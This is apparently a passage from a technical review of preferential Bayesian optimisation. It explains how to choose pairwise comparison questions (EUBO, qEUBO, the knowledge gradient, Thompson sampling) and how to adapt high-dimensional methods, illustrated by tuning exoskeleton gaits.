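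Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then chose among 75 simulated traffic control settings, each with 11 measures of delay and queue length. They could stop whenever they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4:06 min | 20 in 2:37 min |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1:43 min | 12 in 6:14 min |

Both experts preferred ranking to comparing pairs. They arrived at the same setting when they ranked but at different settings when they compared pairs. Each spent more time on the format they used first, so the times don't show which format is faster.

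The results from ranking job offers and traffic statistics may not carry over to exoskeletons, because those items stay on the screen while someone ranks them. Someone ranking exoskeleton gaits would have to remember every gait or repeat some of them.

### Graded comparisons and mixtures with ratings

A user can also say how strongly they prefer one option. In *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes*, Jensen and colleagues let people answer on a bounded continuous scale. They modelled the answers with a variant of the Beta distribution, which describes numbers in such a range. On synthetic data, the GP learned faster from these answers than from plain comparisons. Zintgraf and colleagues decided against this format because they consider preferences ordinal by nature, so a model of preference strength could easily be wrong.

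Another option is to collect ratings and comparisons separately. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model learns. Their model is linear in the items' features, so it is simpler than a GP with a squared exponential kernel, but the idea would work with either.

They simulated 100 items to find out when a mixture of ratings and comparisons helps. When both formats cost the same and the questions were random, mixing them brought no gain, and comparisons alone did slightly better. Mixing helped when a few items were far better than the rest, errors about the best items counted most, and a comparison cost several times as much as a rating. In that scenario, the simulated user rated items first and then mainly compared those with high estimated scores. In the most favourable case, the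 weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

That case had a budget of 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, which no single user could provide. Some of the gain probably also came from choosing the pairs well, because a run with comparisons alone had no earlier ratings to guide the choice.

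Fageot and colleagues suggest that mixtures should be most useful when experiencing an item takes far more effort than judging it. Exoskeleton walks fit this description. Asking for a label after each walk in a 30-walk session adds 30 answers to the comparisons without any extra walking.

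## Choosing the next question without a score

A model that learns from comparisons still needs a rule for choosing the next comparison. Expected improvement, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling all assume that a trial tests one gait and produces one number. Comparisons break this assumption in several ways, and only Thompson sampling can be used almost unchanged.

### Where the rules for ratings break down

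Expected improvement needs a value to beat. Without ratings, programs usually use the highest posterior mean among the gaits already tried. This can stall the search, as a later example shows.

Each question also compares two gaits. The Atalante's million possible gaits form about 500 billion pairs, and if the settings are continuous, the program has to search over twelve numbers instead of six. It can't score each gait separately and take the best two, because they might be nearly identical, and the user would then be guessing which is better.

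Each rating of a gait reduces uncertainty about its utility, but when users only compare options, uncertainty remains high even for those they have already tried, as Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) note in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*. Suppose two gaits have independent utilities with variance 1. Even if the user compared them so often that the difference in utility was known exactly, each utility would keep a variance of 0.5, because comparisons don't measure the utilities' common level. Nine ratings of one gait with noise variance 0.5 would reduce its variance to 0.05. An upper confidence bound with β = 2 would therefore add a bonus of 1.41 to each compared gait, against 0.46 for the rated one and 2 for a gait nobody has tried. Most of that 1.41 comes from uncertainty that is irrelevant to which gait is better.

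Finally, the remaining uncertainty depends on the answer, so before asking, the program has to compute the posterior for both possible answers and weight each by that answer's probability. In the earlier example where A had beaten B once, the variance of their difference after a second comparison averages 0.84.

### Thompson sampling for duels

One example illustrates most of the rules below. Suppose the model's posterior over the utilities of four gaits is Gaussian, and the utilities are independent. A has mean 1 and B has mean 0.8, both with variance 0.5. C and D are unfamiliar, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance σ² is 0.5, so √2·σ is 1.

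Thompson sampling for comparisons, which Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, credit to Siivola and colleagues, independently draws two functions from the posterior instead of one, f₁ and f₂, and asks the user to compare

A = argmax f₁(x) with B = argmax f₂(x)

Choosing the highest point of a sampled function doesn't require a value to beat. The unknown common level doesn't matter either, because adding 10 to the whole function doesn't move its highest point. The chance that a gait is chosen for the question roughly equals its probability of being the best under the model.

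The two draws can pick the same gait, in which case the program can draw again. If only A and B were left as candidates, A would be the better one with probability 0.58, and the draws would coincide 51% of the time. With continuous settings the two gaits are rarely identical, but they become very similar once little uncertainty remains about where the best gait is, and comparing them then provides little information. The program can also reuse the previous gait as one half of the pair and draw only one function.

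The pair model of González and colleagues has no utility function to sample, so their version of Thompson sampling needs the soft Copeland score, which is an option's average probability of winning against all possible opponents. Astudillo and colleagues consider this impractical even for problems of moderate dimension.

### Information gain

Another approach is to ask the question whose answer should reveal the most about the utilities. Li and colleagues did this in ROIAL for labels and comparisons together. For a single comparison, let δ be the difference between the posterior means of A and B, and s the posterior standard deviation of f(A) − f(B). The expected information is

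IG(A, B) = h( Φ( δ / √(s² + 2σ²) ) ) − E[ h( Φ( d / (√2 σ) ) ) ]

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and d is a Gaussian variable with mean δ and variance s². As in ROIAL, the second term removes the uncertainty that comes only from the user's errors. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, estimate the second term by drawing many values of d and averaging.

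In the example, comparing A with B gives 0.28 bits and comparing C with D gives 0.41 bits. This rule therefore selects C and D, the two unfamiliar gaits, although neither is likely to be the best. That suits an experimenter who wants to learn the user's utilities across all gaits, but it wastes questions if the aim is to find one good gait.

Two modifications focus the information gain on the best option. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how much an answer reveals about the location of the maximum. This requires an integral with no exact solution, and the rule was the slowest in the tests by Astudillo and colleagues, taking 13 to 25 seconds to choose a question. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* keeps the previous winner as one option and chooses the challenger by a weighted sum of the information gain and the logarithm of the probability that the challenger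 is better. The experimenter has to set the weight.

### The expected utility of the best option

Lin and colleagues proposed EUBO, the rule that tends to split the comparison graph. Its name stands for the expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(A, B) = E[ max( f(A), f(B) ) ]

If the posterior is Gaussian, or approximated by a Gaussian, this has the exact form

EUBO(A, B) = μ_B + δ Φ(δ / s) + s φ(δ / s)

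where μ_B is the posterior mean of B, and δ and s are as above. The last two terms are the expected improvement of A over B. The score rises when the gaits are good and when the model is unsure which is better. Two nearly identical gaits have an s close to zero, so the second gait adds nothing to their score.

The table scores two pairs from the example.

| Pair | μ_B | δ | s | Last two terms | EUBO |
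|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Some papers print the formula without μ_B. Here, that would select C and D instead of A and B, because the last two terms have a larger sum for C and D. The shortened formula also depends on the order of the gaits. Swapping A and B changes the sum of the last two terms from 0.51 to 0.31, while the full score stays at 1.31. Omitting μ_B doesn't affect the choice only if one gait is fixed in advance, since μ_B is then the same for every candidate. If the fixed gait is the previous winner, EUBO becomes expected improvement over that winner. According to Astudillo and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues used this rule in 2014 to personalise hearing aids.

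Lin and colleagues justify EUBO by asking which question would be best if it were the last one. Suppose the user never errs. If the program recommends the winner, the user's expected utility is exactly the pair's EUBO, and a better recommendation could only raise it. For any other question, consider the two gaits the program would recommend, one after each possible answer. The EUBO of that pair is at least as high as the expected utility from asking the original question, because the better of the two gaits is never worse than the one the program would have recommended. So the pair with the highest EUBO is the best last question.

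When the user errs, this is only approximately true. Lin and colleagues proved that, under the probit likelihood, the pair chosen by EUBO leads to an expected utility at most 0.43σ below what the best last question would achieve with a user who never errs. In the example, this limit is 0.30.

In their own application, unlike in gait tuning, a second model predicted the results of each design, such as a vehicle's safety measurements, and the decision-maker compared these predicted results. Simulated decision-makers picked the worse option 10% of the time. EUBO did at least as well as the other rules throughout a first session of questions. Information gain was slightly behind EUBO when both rules were limited to results that seemed achievable.

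### Questions with more than two options

Astudillo and colleagues applied EUBO directly to preferential Bayesian optimisation and extended it to questions in which the user picks the best of q options:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[ max( f(x₁), …, f(x_q) ) ]

The argument about the best last question still holds. The average has no exact formula for more than two options, so the program estimates it from random draws.

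The researchers compared qEUBO with other rules for choosing questions on six problems with four to seven parameters. Three were standard test functions, and the others were a car cabin design, preferences for sushi and an animation of fire. For the animation, people had looked at 100 pairs of clips and judged which clip in each pair looked more like fire, and the researchers fitted a function to these answers to simulate further ones. After a set of random questions, each rule chose 150 more. With two options per question, qEUBO found the best solutions on every problem except the car cabin. A version of expected improvement generally came second and Thompson sampling third.

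qEUBO reached the same quality with fewer questions when each question offered four options instead of two, but going from four to six helped little. This comparison is by number of questions, and in an exoskeleton experiment a four-option question requires four walks. Its answer shows only that the winner was preferred to each of the other three. An experimenter limited mainly by the amount of walking should not expect an equal reduction in walking.

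On average, qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds to choose a question. Astudillo and colleagues suggest hiding this delay by computing the next question for each possible answer to the current one while the user is still deciding.

The tests of qEUBO also varied how often simulated users made mistakes when comparing two options from the top 1% of the range. qEUBO's lead was largest at an error rate of 10% and smaller at 20% and 30%, as one would expect, because its justification assumes correct answers.

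### How expected improvement can stall

The expected improvement rule in these tests scores a pair by

EI(A, B) = E[ max( 0, max( f(A), f(B) ) − I ) ]

where I is the highest posterior mean among the options already tried. The only difference from EUBO is that I is subtracted and negative results count as zero. Early in a session, when I is low, the better of two options usually exceeds it and the two rules choose similar questions.

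When the utility of the incumbent, the best gait found so far, is well known, including it in a pair adds no improvement, so a rule that selects pairs by improvement leaves it out. This makes sense with ratings, because measuring a well-known gait again is pointless. But with pairwise comparisons, comparing a new gait with the incumbent is the main way to find out whether the new one is better.

Astudillo and colleagues constructed an example with four options in which this failure is permanent. Option 1 has a known utility of −1, and option 2 has a known utility of 0. Options 3 and 4 are either both good, with utilities 1 and 0.5, or both bad, with utilities −0.5 and −1. Their order is unknown in both cases. Suppose they are good with probability 0.3. The pairs then have the following scores.

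| Pair | Expected improvement | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.300 | −0.050 |

Expected improvement compares options 3 and 4. The answer shows which of them is better, but not whether either is better than option 2, so the rule selects the same comparison forever and the program always recommends option 2. This loses 1 unit of utility whenever options 3 and 4 are good, or 0.3 on average. EUBO compares option 2 with one of them, which soon shows whether they are good.

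In a less artificial test, the initial data contained many comparisons with one known good solution to a seven-parameter problem. Expected improvement stalled again, while qEUBO kept finding better solutions. Experimenters are often in a similar position, with a satisfactory setting that they want to improve.

Astudillo and colleagues proved that with qEUBO, the expected loss from the final recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The proof requires that the pairs come from a finite set of options, along with further conditions. For example, it holds if the difference between any two options' utilities always lies between two fixed positive numbers, or if the user has the same error rate for every pair. An ordinary GP with the probit likelihood meets neither condition, because two utilities can be arbitrarily close and the user makes more errors when they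 are.

### Hallucinated answers

It is also possible to keep the rating-based rules and change the data they receive. Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama, in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Hallucination Believer*, and later in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, used the leads from the exact posterior, the winner's felt utility minus the loser's in each answer. The method works like this:

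1. Draw one set of positive leads, as in the sampling method for the exact posterior.
2. Treat these invented numbers as ratings of differences, which makes the posterior an ordinary GP.
3. Apply a standard rule, such as expected improvement or the upper confidence bound.
4. After the next answer, discard the leads and draw new ones.

In the earlier example of two unrelated gaits, A beat B once. If the draw gives A a lead of 1.2, the means are 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, and each variance is 0.67. A lead of 3 would change the means to 1 and −1 but leave the variances the same. So the usual formulas work again, and the uncertainty no longer depends on the size of the result.

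The exact variance in this example is 0.79. The missing 0.12 appears as variation in the means from one draw to the next, and this variation makes the search explore as Thompson sampling does. Using a single draw also takes much less computation than averaging over the exact posterior, which needs many draws, and it keeps that posterior's lopsided shape, which the Laplace approximation ignores. But the standard rules score one gait at a time, so the program still has to choose another gait to compare with the selected one, such as the current favourite.

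### The exact knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient scores a question by how much the answer should raise the expected utility of the final recommendation. EUBO estimates this assuming the user makes no errors. Wu and Gardner showed in 2026 that one can also calculate the effect of a noisy answer to a comparison exactly if the current posterior is a GP and the likelihood is probit.

If A wins, the expected utility of any gait x becomes

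m_A(x) = μ(x) + ( φ(τ) / Φ(τ) ) · Cov( f(x), f(A) − f(B) ) / √(s² + 2σ²), where τ = δ / √(s² + 2σ²)

The formula for m_B(x), the expected utility if B wins, follows by swapping A and B. The knowledge gradient is then

KG(A, B) = Φ(τ) · max m_A(x) + Φ(−τ) · max m_B(x) − max μ(x)

where Φ(τ) is the probability that A wins and each maximum is over all gaits x.

The derivation uses the same idea as the hallucination method. "The user prefers A to B" means a Gaussian variable, the lead, is positive. There is a known formula for the average of one Gaussian variable given that another is positive, even though the posterior after such an answer is not Gaussian.

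Ratings have no such closed form, even though their posterior stays Gaussian. A rating could take any value, and different values can make different gaits look best, so the program has to average a maximum over infinitely many outcomes. The calculation is easier for a comparison because it has only two outcomes.

The program still has to search for the maxima. Wu and Gardner do this in a single search over four gaits, the two in the question and the one to recommend after each of the two possible answers. Each Atalante gait has six parameters, so the search covers 24 numbers.

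In the four-gait example, if A beat B, A's expected utility would rise from 1 to 1.25. If B won, its expected utility would rise from 0.8 to 1.11 and A's would fall to 0.69, so the program would recommend B. The next table compares the three scores for three of the pairs.

| Pair | EUBO | Information gain | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.31 | 0.28 bits | 0.19 |
| A and C | 1.14 | 0.30 bits | 0.05 |
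| C and D | 0.56 | 0.41 bits | 0 |

After the program compares A and B, the gait it recommends has an expected utility of 1.19, while EUBO's figure of 1.31 assumes an error-free answer. The shortfall of 0.12 is well below the guaranteed limit of 0.30. The knowledge gradient assigns no value to comparing C with D because the program would recommend A whatever the answer. This is a limitation of looking only one question ahead, since learning about C and D could still help later.

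Wu and Gardner tested their rule on six functions with two to seven parameters. They averaged results over 20 runs, each with 100 chosen questions after the initial random ones. They set the noise so that simulated users made mistakes on 10% or 30% of comparisons between options in the top 1% of the range. With the lower noise, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on all but one function. It also beat nearly all of them with the higher noise. Expected improvement, with no adjustment for comparisons, was competitive with both the knowledge gradient and EUBO, so the stalling that Astudillo and colleagues found can happen in particular situations but is not a general result.

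The knowledge gradient did worse than EUBO in one case, the two-parameter Levy function with users who never err. After 50 questions, EUBO's recommendation was 0.0182 below the optimum and the knowledge gradient's was 0.0191 below. Once both rules had found the right region, EUBO chose pairs very close to the estimated best option. The knowledge gradient chose options further apart, on either side of it, because its noise level was set to 1 when the true level was zero, which lowered the estimated value of comparing similar options. The resulting difference is tiny. With real users, who often answer close to chance when two options are similar, the wider pairs may well be better.

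### Regret guarantees

Benchmarks with 100 questions can't show whether a rule will keep improving. Bounds on the rule's cumulative regret over T questions address this. Each question compares two options, so its regret is the utility of the best option overall minus the average utility of those two.

In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), Kayal, Vakili and colleagues proved the strongest of the bounds discussed here. They make the following assumptions:

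- The user's answers follow the logistic likelihood.
- The kernel is known, and the utility function belongs to the space of functions that this kernel can represent. Its norm in that space, a measure of how large and uneven it is, is at most a known number B.
- The number of options is finite, although it can be very large.
- T exceeds some constant that doesn't depend on T itself.

Their bound contains the maximum information gain Γ(T), which is the most that T answers could reveal about the function under a given kernel. The table compares growth rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

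| Answers | Method | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Upper confidence bound | Γ(T) √T |
| Ratings | Best known methods | √(Γ(T) T) |
| Comparisons | POP-BO | (Γ(T) T)^(3/4) |
| Comparisons | MaxMinLCB | κ² Γ(T) √T |
| Comparisons | Kayal and colleagues | √(Γ(T) T) |

Principled Optimistic Preferential Bayesian Optimization (POP-BO), a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, reuses one option from the previous question and pairs it with the option that has the highest upper confidence bound on being preferred to it. MaxMinLCB, a method by Pásztor and colleagues from the same year, chooses the two options as opponents in a game.

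For the squared exponential kernel, Γ(T) grows only like a power of log T, so halving the average regret per question takes about 4 times as many questions under the bound of Kayal and colleagues, but 16 times as many under POP-BO's. For the rougher Matérn kernels, Γ(T) grows like T^(d / (2ν + d)), where d is the number of parameters and ν sets the smoothness. With six parameters and the common choice ν = 2.5, the bound of Kayal and colleagues grows like T^0.77. The bounds for POP-BO and MaxMinLCB grow faster than T, so they don't guarantee that the average regret falls. At this smoothness, POP-BO's bound grows more slowly than T only for one or two parameters, and MaxMinLCB's only for up to four.

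The factor κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes when one option is far better than the other, so that the answers say little about how much better it is. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Kayal and colleagues removed it from the growth rate by soon discarding poor options. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Within a round, ask about the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain.
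2. At the end of the round, fit the model to that round's answers.
3. Drop every option that is very probably worse than some other option, then start the next round with those that remain.

With 30 questions, the rounds would have 6, 14 and 10 questions. In the first step, the formula for uncertainty uses only the pairs, not the answers. The questions chosen within a round therefore don't depend on that round's answers, which allows tighter confidence intervals. The method is designed to restore this independence, which numerical ratings provide automatically.

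Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of ratings. The two numbers could still differ by any constant factor, and each comparison involves two options. Their argument that this rate can't be improved is informal, as they acknowledge, because the known limit for ratings assumes Gaussian noise, while the logistic likelihood corresponds to Gumbel noise.

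In experiments, their algorithm had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB on one-parameter functions sampled to satisfy the theory's assumptions, on the Ackley function, and on restaurant choices based on Yelp ratings. The restaurant test used 275 restaurants, each described by 32 numbers computed from its reviews. Regret was high in the early rounds, when the algorithm was only exploring, which would be a drawback for someone walking in an exoskeleton. The experiments did not include EUBO.

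Setting POP-BO's parameters requires direct function values, which someone who can only compare gaits can't provide. Kayal and colleagues' algorithm has a similar problem because its confidence intervals contain B and κ, which both depend on the unknown utility function. An experimenter would have to guess these numbers or tune them on simulated users, and the guarantee would hold only if the chosen values were large enough.

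*A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* proves that Thompson sampling performs as well with comparisons as standard Thompson sampling does with ratings. The proof uses the fact that, in any sampled function, the option most likely to win a comparison is the same whichever option it is compared with.

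## What high-dimensional methods take from numerical ratings

Choosing good questions is harder when the options have many parameters, and researchers designed most of the remedies for use with numerical ratings. Whether a remedy also works with comparisons depends partly on what makes the problem "high-dimensional". There may be too many options to compute with, too few answers near any one option, or just many numbers describing each option.

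### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

A program that tracks the utility of all million gaits on a six-parameter grid at once needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, or about 8 terabytes. Tucker and colleagues note that earlier preference-based methods divided the whole range into a grid before the session and updated the model at every grid point after each answer. But the posterior formulas need a matrix only for the gaits the user has tried, and the program can predict the utility of any other gait when necessary. Li and colleagues considered 500 random gaits instead of all 1,750, which reduced the computation for such matrices by a factor of about 43, because it grows with the cube of the number of gaits.

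Without a grid, the program still has to search for the option with the highest acquisition score. *Expected Coordinate Improvement for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Zhan, 2024) states that existing algorithms do this efficiently for expected improvement with fewer than 20 parameters. The search becomes very difficult near 100 parameters because the score often has many peaks separated by flat regions.

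Data become sparse as the number of parameters grows, and a faster computer doesn't fix that. The typical distance between two random options grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so fewer answers are close enough to a new option to be informative about it. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) examined a GP whose lengthscales were half of each parameter's range. With 18 parameters, evenly spread observations were practically unrelated under the model until there were about 3,000 of them. With 24 parameters, even 5,000 were not enough. This problem comes from the kernel, so it affects both ratings and comparisons.

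A pairwise GP can work even when each item has a long description. In a 2005 text-retrieval test, Chu and Ghahramani used 201 medical documents that experts had judged definitely relevant, possibly relevant or irrelevant to a query. They described each document by 576 numbers, one for each word that appeared in at least three documents, excluding very common words such as "the". There were 12,635 pairs in which one document was more relevant than the other. They trained a pairwise GP on 100 to 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Their graph of the error rates only goes up to 20%, while guessing would give 50%.

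Chu and Ghahramani used a linear kernel for this test, k(x, x′) = Σᵢ xᵢx′ᵢ, which has no lengthscales to learn and makes the utility a weighted sum of the 576 numbers. The task was also easier than searching for the best gait. With 1,000 training pairs, each document appeared in about ten on average, so the model mostly ranked documents it had already seen and didn't have to find the best of all possible combinations of 576 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that describing each item with 576 numbers doesn't by itself prevent learning from comparisons, but it doesn't show that an optimiser could handle 576 adjustable parameters.

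### Where a rating can enter

Li and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most high-dimensional GP methods required quantitative feedback, citing random embeddings and additive models. Both took numbers as input, but their central ideas don't necessarily depend on numbers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) points out that if the utilities follow a GP, so do the differences between them, because subtraction is a linear operation. This is true for every kernel, so any assumption that a method builds into the kernel, or into the set of options it considers, carries over to comparisons unchanged. Problems can arise only where a method uses the ratings for something else.

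### Random embeddings

A utility function can have many parameters but change in only a few directions. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Zoghi and colleagues, 2013) defines the effective dimension as the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains these directions. Moving at right angles to that subspace leaves the utility unchanged.

Their method, REMBO, searches a small random subspace instead of the full space:

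1. Choose a dimension d, and draw a matrix A with one row per parameter and d columns, filled with independent Gaussian numbers.
2. Choose a point y in d dimensions with an ordinary acquisition rule.
3. Let the user rate the option Ay. If Ay lies outside the allowed range, use the nearest allowed option instead.
4. Update a GP over the d-dimensional points and return to step 2.

Suppose that only step length and step duration affect comfort, and d is 2. The two rows of A for these parameters form a random 2 × 2 matrix, which is invertible with probability 1. So for any combination of length and duration, there is a y that produces it. A also sets the other four parameters, but their values don't affect comfort. Wang and colleagues proved the general result for any d at least as large as the effective dimension, ignoring the limits on the parameters.

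With those limits, the program must also set the size of the region of y values it searches. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on how far the best y can lie from the centre when the important directions are individual parameters. The bound is ten times larger if the guaranteed probability that the region contains this y is 99% instead of 90%, and a larger region is harder to search.

REMBO uses ratings only for the GP posterior and for expected improvement over the best observed value. The random matrix and the proofs don't involve them. A comparison of two gaits is also a comparison of two points y and y′, so to learn from comparisons, REMBO needs only a new likelihood and a rule for choosing pairs.

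The experimenter still has to guess d. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (Qian, Shu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small subspace and enlarges it whenever the best value stops improving. It keeps the earlier columns of the matrix, so old data remain valid in the larger subspace. This would work for comparisons too. But the number of dimensions it adds next depends on how much the best rating rose after previous additions. Suppose the best rating was 5 with two dimensions, 7 with four and 7.5 with six. The gain per added dimension fell from 1 to 0.25, so the method next adds one dimension instead of two.

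Comparisons of the three winners might show only that each subspace was better than the last. A pairwise GP could estimate the gains, and its arbitrary level and scale would not matter, because the rule uses only the relative sizes of the gains. However, the GP would have to infer those sizes mainly from how often the user makes mistakes, which takes many answers to estimate.

### One line at a time

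LineBO (Kirschner et al., 2019) considers only the options on a single line through the space, then moves to another line. The line can be random or can follow one parameter. With ten settings for each of the six parameters, a line that varies only step length contains ten gaits, while the full space contains a million. Choosing the next option therefore takes much less computation, but the data points are no closer together if the GP still covers all six parameters.

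Zhan's own method chooses the parameter more carefully, by calculating the highest expected improvement from changing each parameter of the best option so far alone. It then works through the parameters from most to least promising. The method uses ratings to fit the GP posterior and to set the benchmark for improvement, which is the best observed value. With comparisons, the best option so far can itself be the benchmark, and the program can use EUBO to choose its challenger. Tucker and colleagues had adapted line search to comparisons by 2020, an early exception to the claim by Li and colleagues.

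### Additive and sparse kernels

Additive methods assume that the utility is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters, such as

f(x) = f₁(length, duration) + f₂(width, height) + f₃(roll, pitch)

The kernel is then also a sum. In the simplest case, with one function per parameter and equal prior variances, two gaits that are one lengthscale apart in all six parameters have correlation 0.61, compared with 0.05 under the usual kernel. If two gaits agree in five parameters and differ greatly in the sixth, their correlation is 0.83 instead of nearly zero. Each answer therefore gives information about many more gaits, provided the assumption is right. Zhan considers this assumption often too strong, and later methods relax it by letting the groups overlap.

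Each rating is a noisy observation of the sum of the separate functions, and the GP is used to infer each function's contribution. A comparison instead gives a noisy observation of the sign of the summed differences between the two gaits' function values, so only the likelihood has to change. Any group of parameters with the same values in both gaits cancels out. For example, if the gaits differ only in pelvis roll, the answer gives direct information only about f₃.

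The 2015 method by Kandasamy and colleagues saves further computation by using an upper confidence bound to search each group separately and then combining the results. Thompson sampling can also search each group separately when the data are comparisons, because a function drawn from an additive GP is a sum of parts that the program can maximise independently. EUBO doesn't allow this, because taking the better part from each group doesn't identify the better of two sums.

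SAASBO (Eriksson and Jankowiak, *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Sparse Axis-Aligned Subspaces*, 2021) keeps the usual kernel but assumes that most parameters hardly matter. For each parameter i with lengthscale ℓᵢ, it defines ρᵢ = 1/ℓᵢ², which is near zero when the lengthscale is so long that the parameter has no effect. Each ρᵢ has a half-Cauchy prior, a distribution with most of its mass near zero and a long tail. A shared number τ sets the scale of these priors and has its own half-Cauchy prior. If τ is 0.1, only about 1.6% of parameters have lengthscales shorter than half their range under this prior. As data accumulate, more of the ρᵢ can move away from zero. Without such a prior, the model typically overfits badly because it can use irrelevant parameters to fit noise.

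The method averages over many plausible sets of lengthscales instead of picking one. With ratings, it can calculate the probability of the data exactly for each set, but with comparisons it has to approximate that probability every time or sample the utilities along with the lengthscales. The prior stays the same and only the likelihood changes, but the extra computation makes an already slow method slower.

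### Trust regions

TuRBO, published by Eriksson and colleagues in 2019, searches only within a trust region, a box around the best option so far. The box doubles in size after several successes in a row and halves after several failures in a row. If it becomes too small, the search starts again elsewhere. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that TuRBO needs numerical values to identify successes, because a trial succeeds if its value is higher than the best observed so far.

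This test reduces the rating to a yes-or-no answer, which a comparison with the incumbent provides directly. The comparison can even be more reliable. Suppose the incumbent has utility 0 but once received a lucky rating of 1, and a new gait has utility 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.5, the new gait's rating exceeds 1 only 24% of the time. In a new comparison with the same noise, the user prefers the new gait 69% of the time. But a gait that is worse than the incumbent by 0.5 wins 31% of the time and replaces it. For each comparison, the user must also remember the incumbent or walk with it again.

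The rest of TuRBO needs only the new likelihood and a suitable acquisition rule. When Menn and colleagues adapted TuRBO to comparisons, they kept its rules for resizing the box.

### Gradient estimation

GIBO, a 2021 method by Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe, improves an option by moving it along the utility's gradient, the direction in which the utility rises fastest. The derivative of a GP is also a GP, so the model can estimate the gradient and the uncertainty of that estimate. Before each move, GIBO runs as many trials as there are parameters, choosing each to reduce the uncertainty about the gradient as much as possible.

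With ratings, the covariance of the gradient at the current option x is

∇∇′k(x, x) − ∇k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ ∇k(x)

where ∇ means differentiation with respect to x and the last factor is the derivative of the covariances with the rated options. No rating appears in the formula, so GIBO can score possible trials in advance.

With comparisons, K + σ²I becomes K + Λ⁻¹, where Λ is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation, slightly corrected to make it invertible. Λ depends on the user's answers. For example, with a single parameter, lengthscale 1, prior variance 1 and σ² = 0.5, the slope also has prior variance 1. Rating an option one lengthscale away reduces the slope's variance to 0.75, whatever the rating. Comparing that option with the current one reduces the slope's exact variance to 0.87. Repeating the comparison reduces it to 0.81 if the user gives the same answer and to 0.77 if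 they change their answer.

GIBO's central calculation fails with comparisons. Menn and colleagues replaced it with an average over both possible answers, but this requires fitting the model twice for every candidate. A pairwise GP still estimates the gradient from the answers, and the program can move along it as before.

### Lengthscales that grow with the dimension

All of these methods restrict the utility function or the search. Hvarfner and colleagues found that a plain GP often does well without such restrictions if its lengthscales grow with the square root of the number of parameters, D, to offset the growing distance between options. They gave the lengthscales a log-normal prior whose most probable value is proportional to √D and is about 0.5 for six parameters. The table shows the correlation between two options at the typical (root-mean-square) distance between random points when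 each parameter ranges from 0 to 1.

| Parameters | Correlation with lengthscale 0.5 | Scaled lengthscale | Correlation with scaled lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.0 | 0.14 |

Short lengthscales also distort the search. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that when observations are uncorrelated under the model, expected improvement picks a next option close to the best one observed, although many researchers believed that it explores too widely in high dimensions. If the best value is two prior standard deviations above the mean, the next option has a correlation of at least 0.75 with the best one, so under a squared exponential kernel it lies within about 0.75 lengthscales of it.

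Hvarfner and colleagues tested a plain GP with the scaled prior on five applied problems with 124 to 6,392 parameters. It did best on three of them, including the largest, controlling a simulated humanoid. SAASBO was better on the 124-parameter problem, and a subspace method was better on one where starting near the centre of the range helped. On synthetic functions with only a few important parameters, SAASBO did best on average, and the plain GP came second but took a small fraction of the time. Hvarfner and colleagues still recommend specialised methods when the experimenter knows that the problem has the structure those methods assume.

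Later work supports long lengthscales but questions the need for this particular prior. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fits the lengthscales by maximum likelihood, starting the numerical search at √D/10. Starting at a constant 0.69 led to similar lengthscales on problems with 124 and 180 parameters, but made no progress on the larger ones. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes smoothness to its limit with a modified linear kernel, because lengthscales that grow faster than √D would eventually leave only constant functions in the prior. Chu and Ghahramani's text experiment also used a linear kernel, although its model only had to rank documents.

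No published study appears to have tested dimension-scaled lengthscales with comparisons. BoTorch, a widely used software library for Bayesian optimisation, now scales lengthscales with the dimension by default when the data are ratings. Under the default prior of its pairwise GP, the most probable lengthscale is 0.52 for any number of parameters. Menn and colleagues used this pairwise GP on problems with up to 102 parameters but capped the lengthscales at 0.5, partly to keep their gradient steps from getting too large. Under the scaled prior, the most probable lengthscale for 102 parameters would have been about 2.1. Their results therefore can't show how well a global search with comparisons would do with longer lengthscales.

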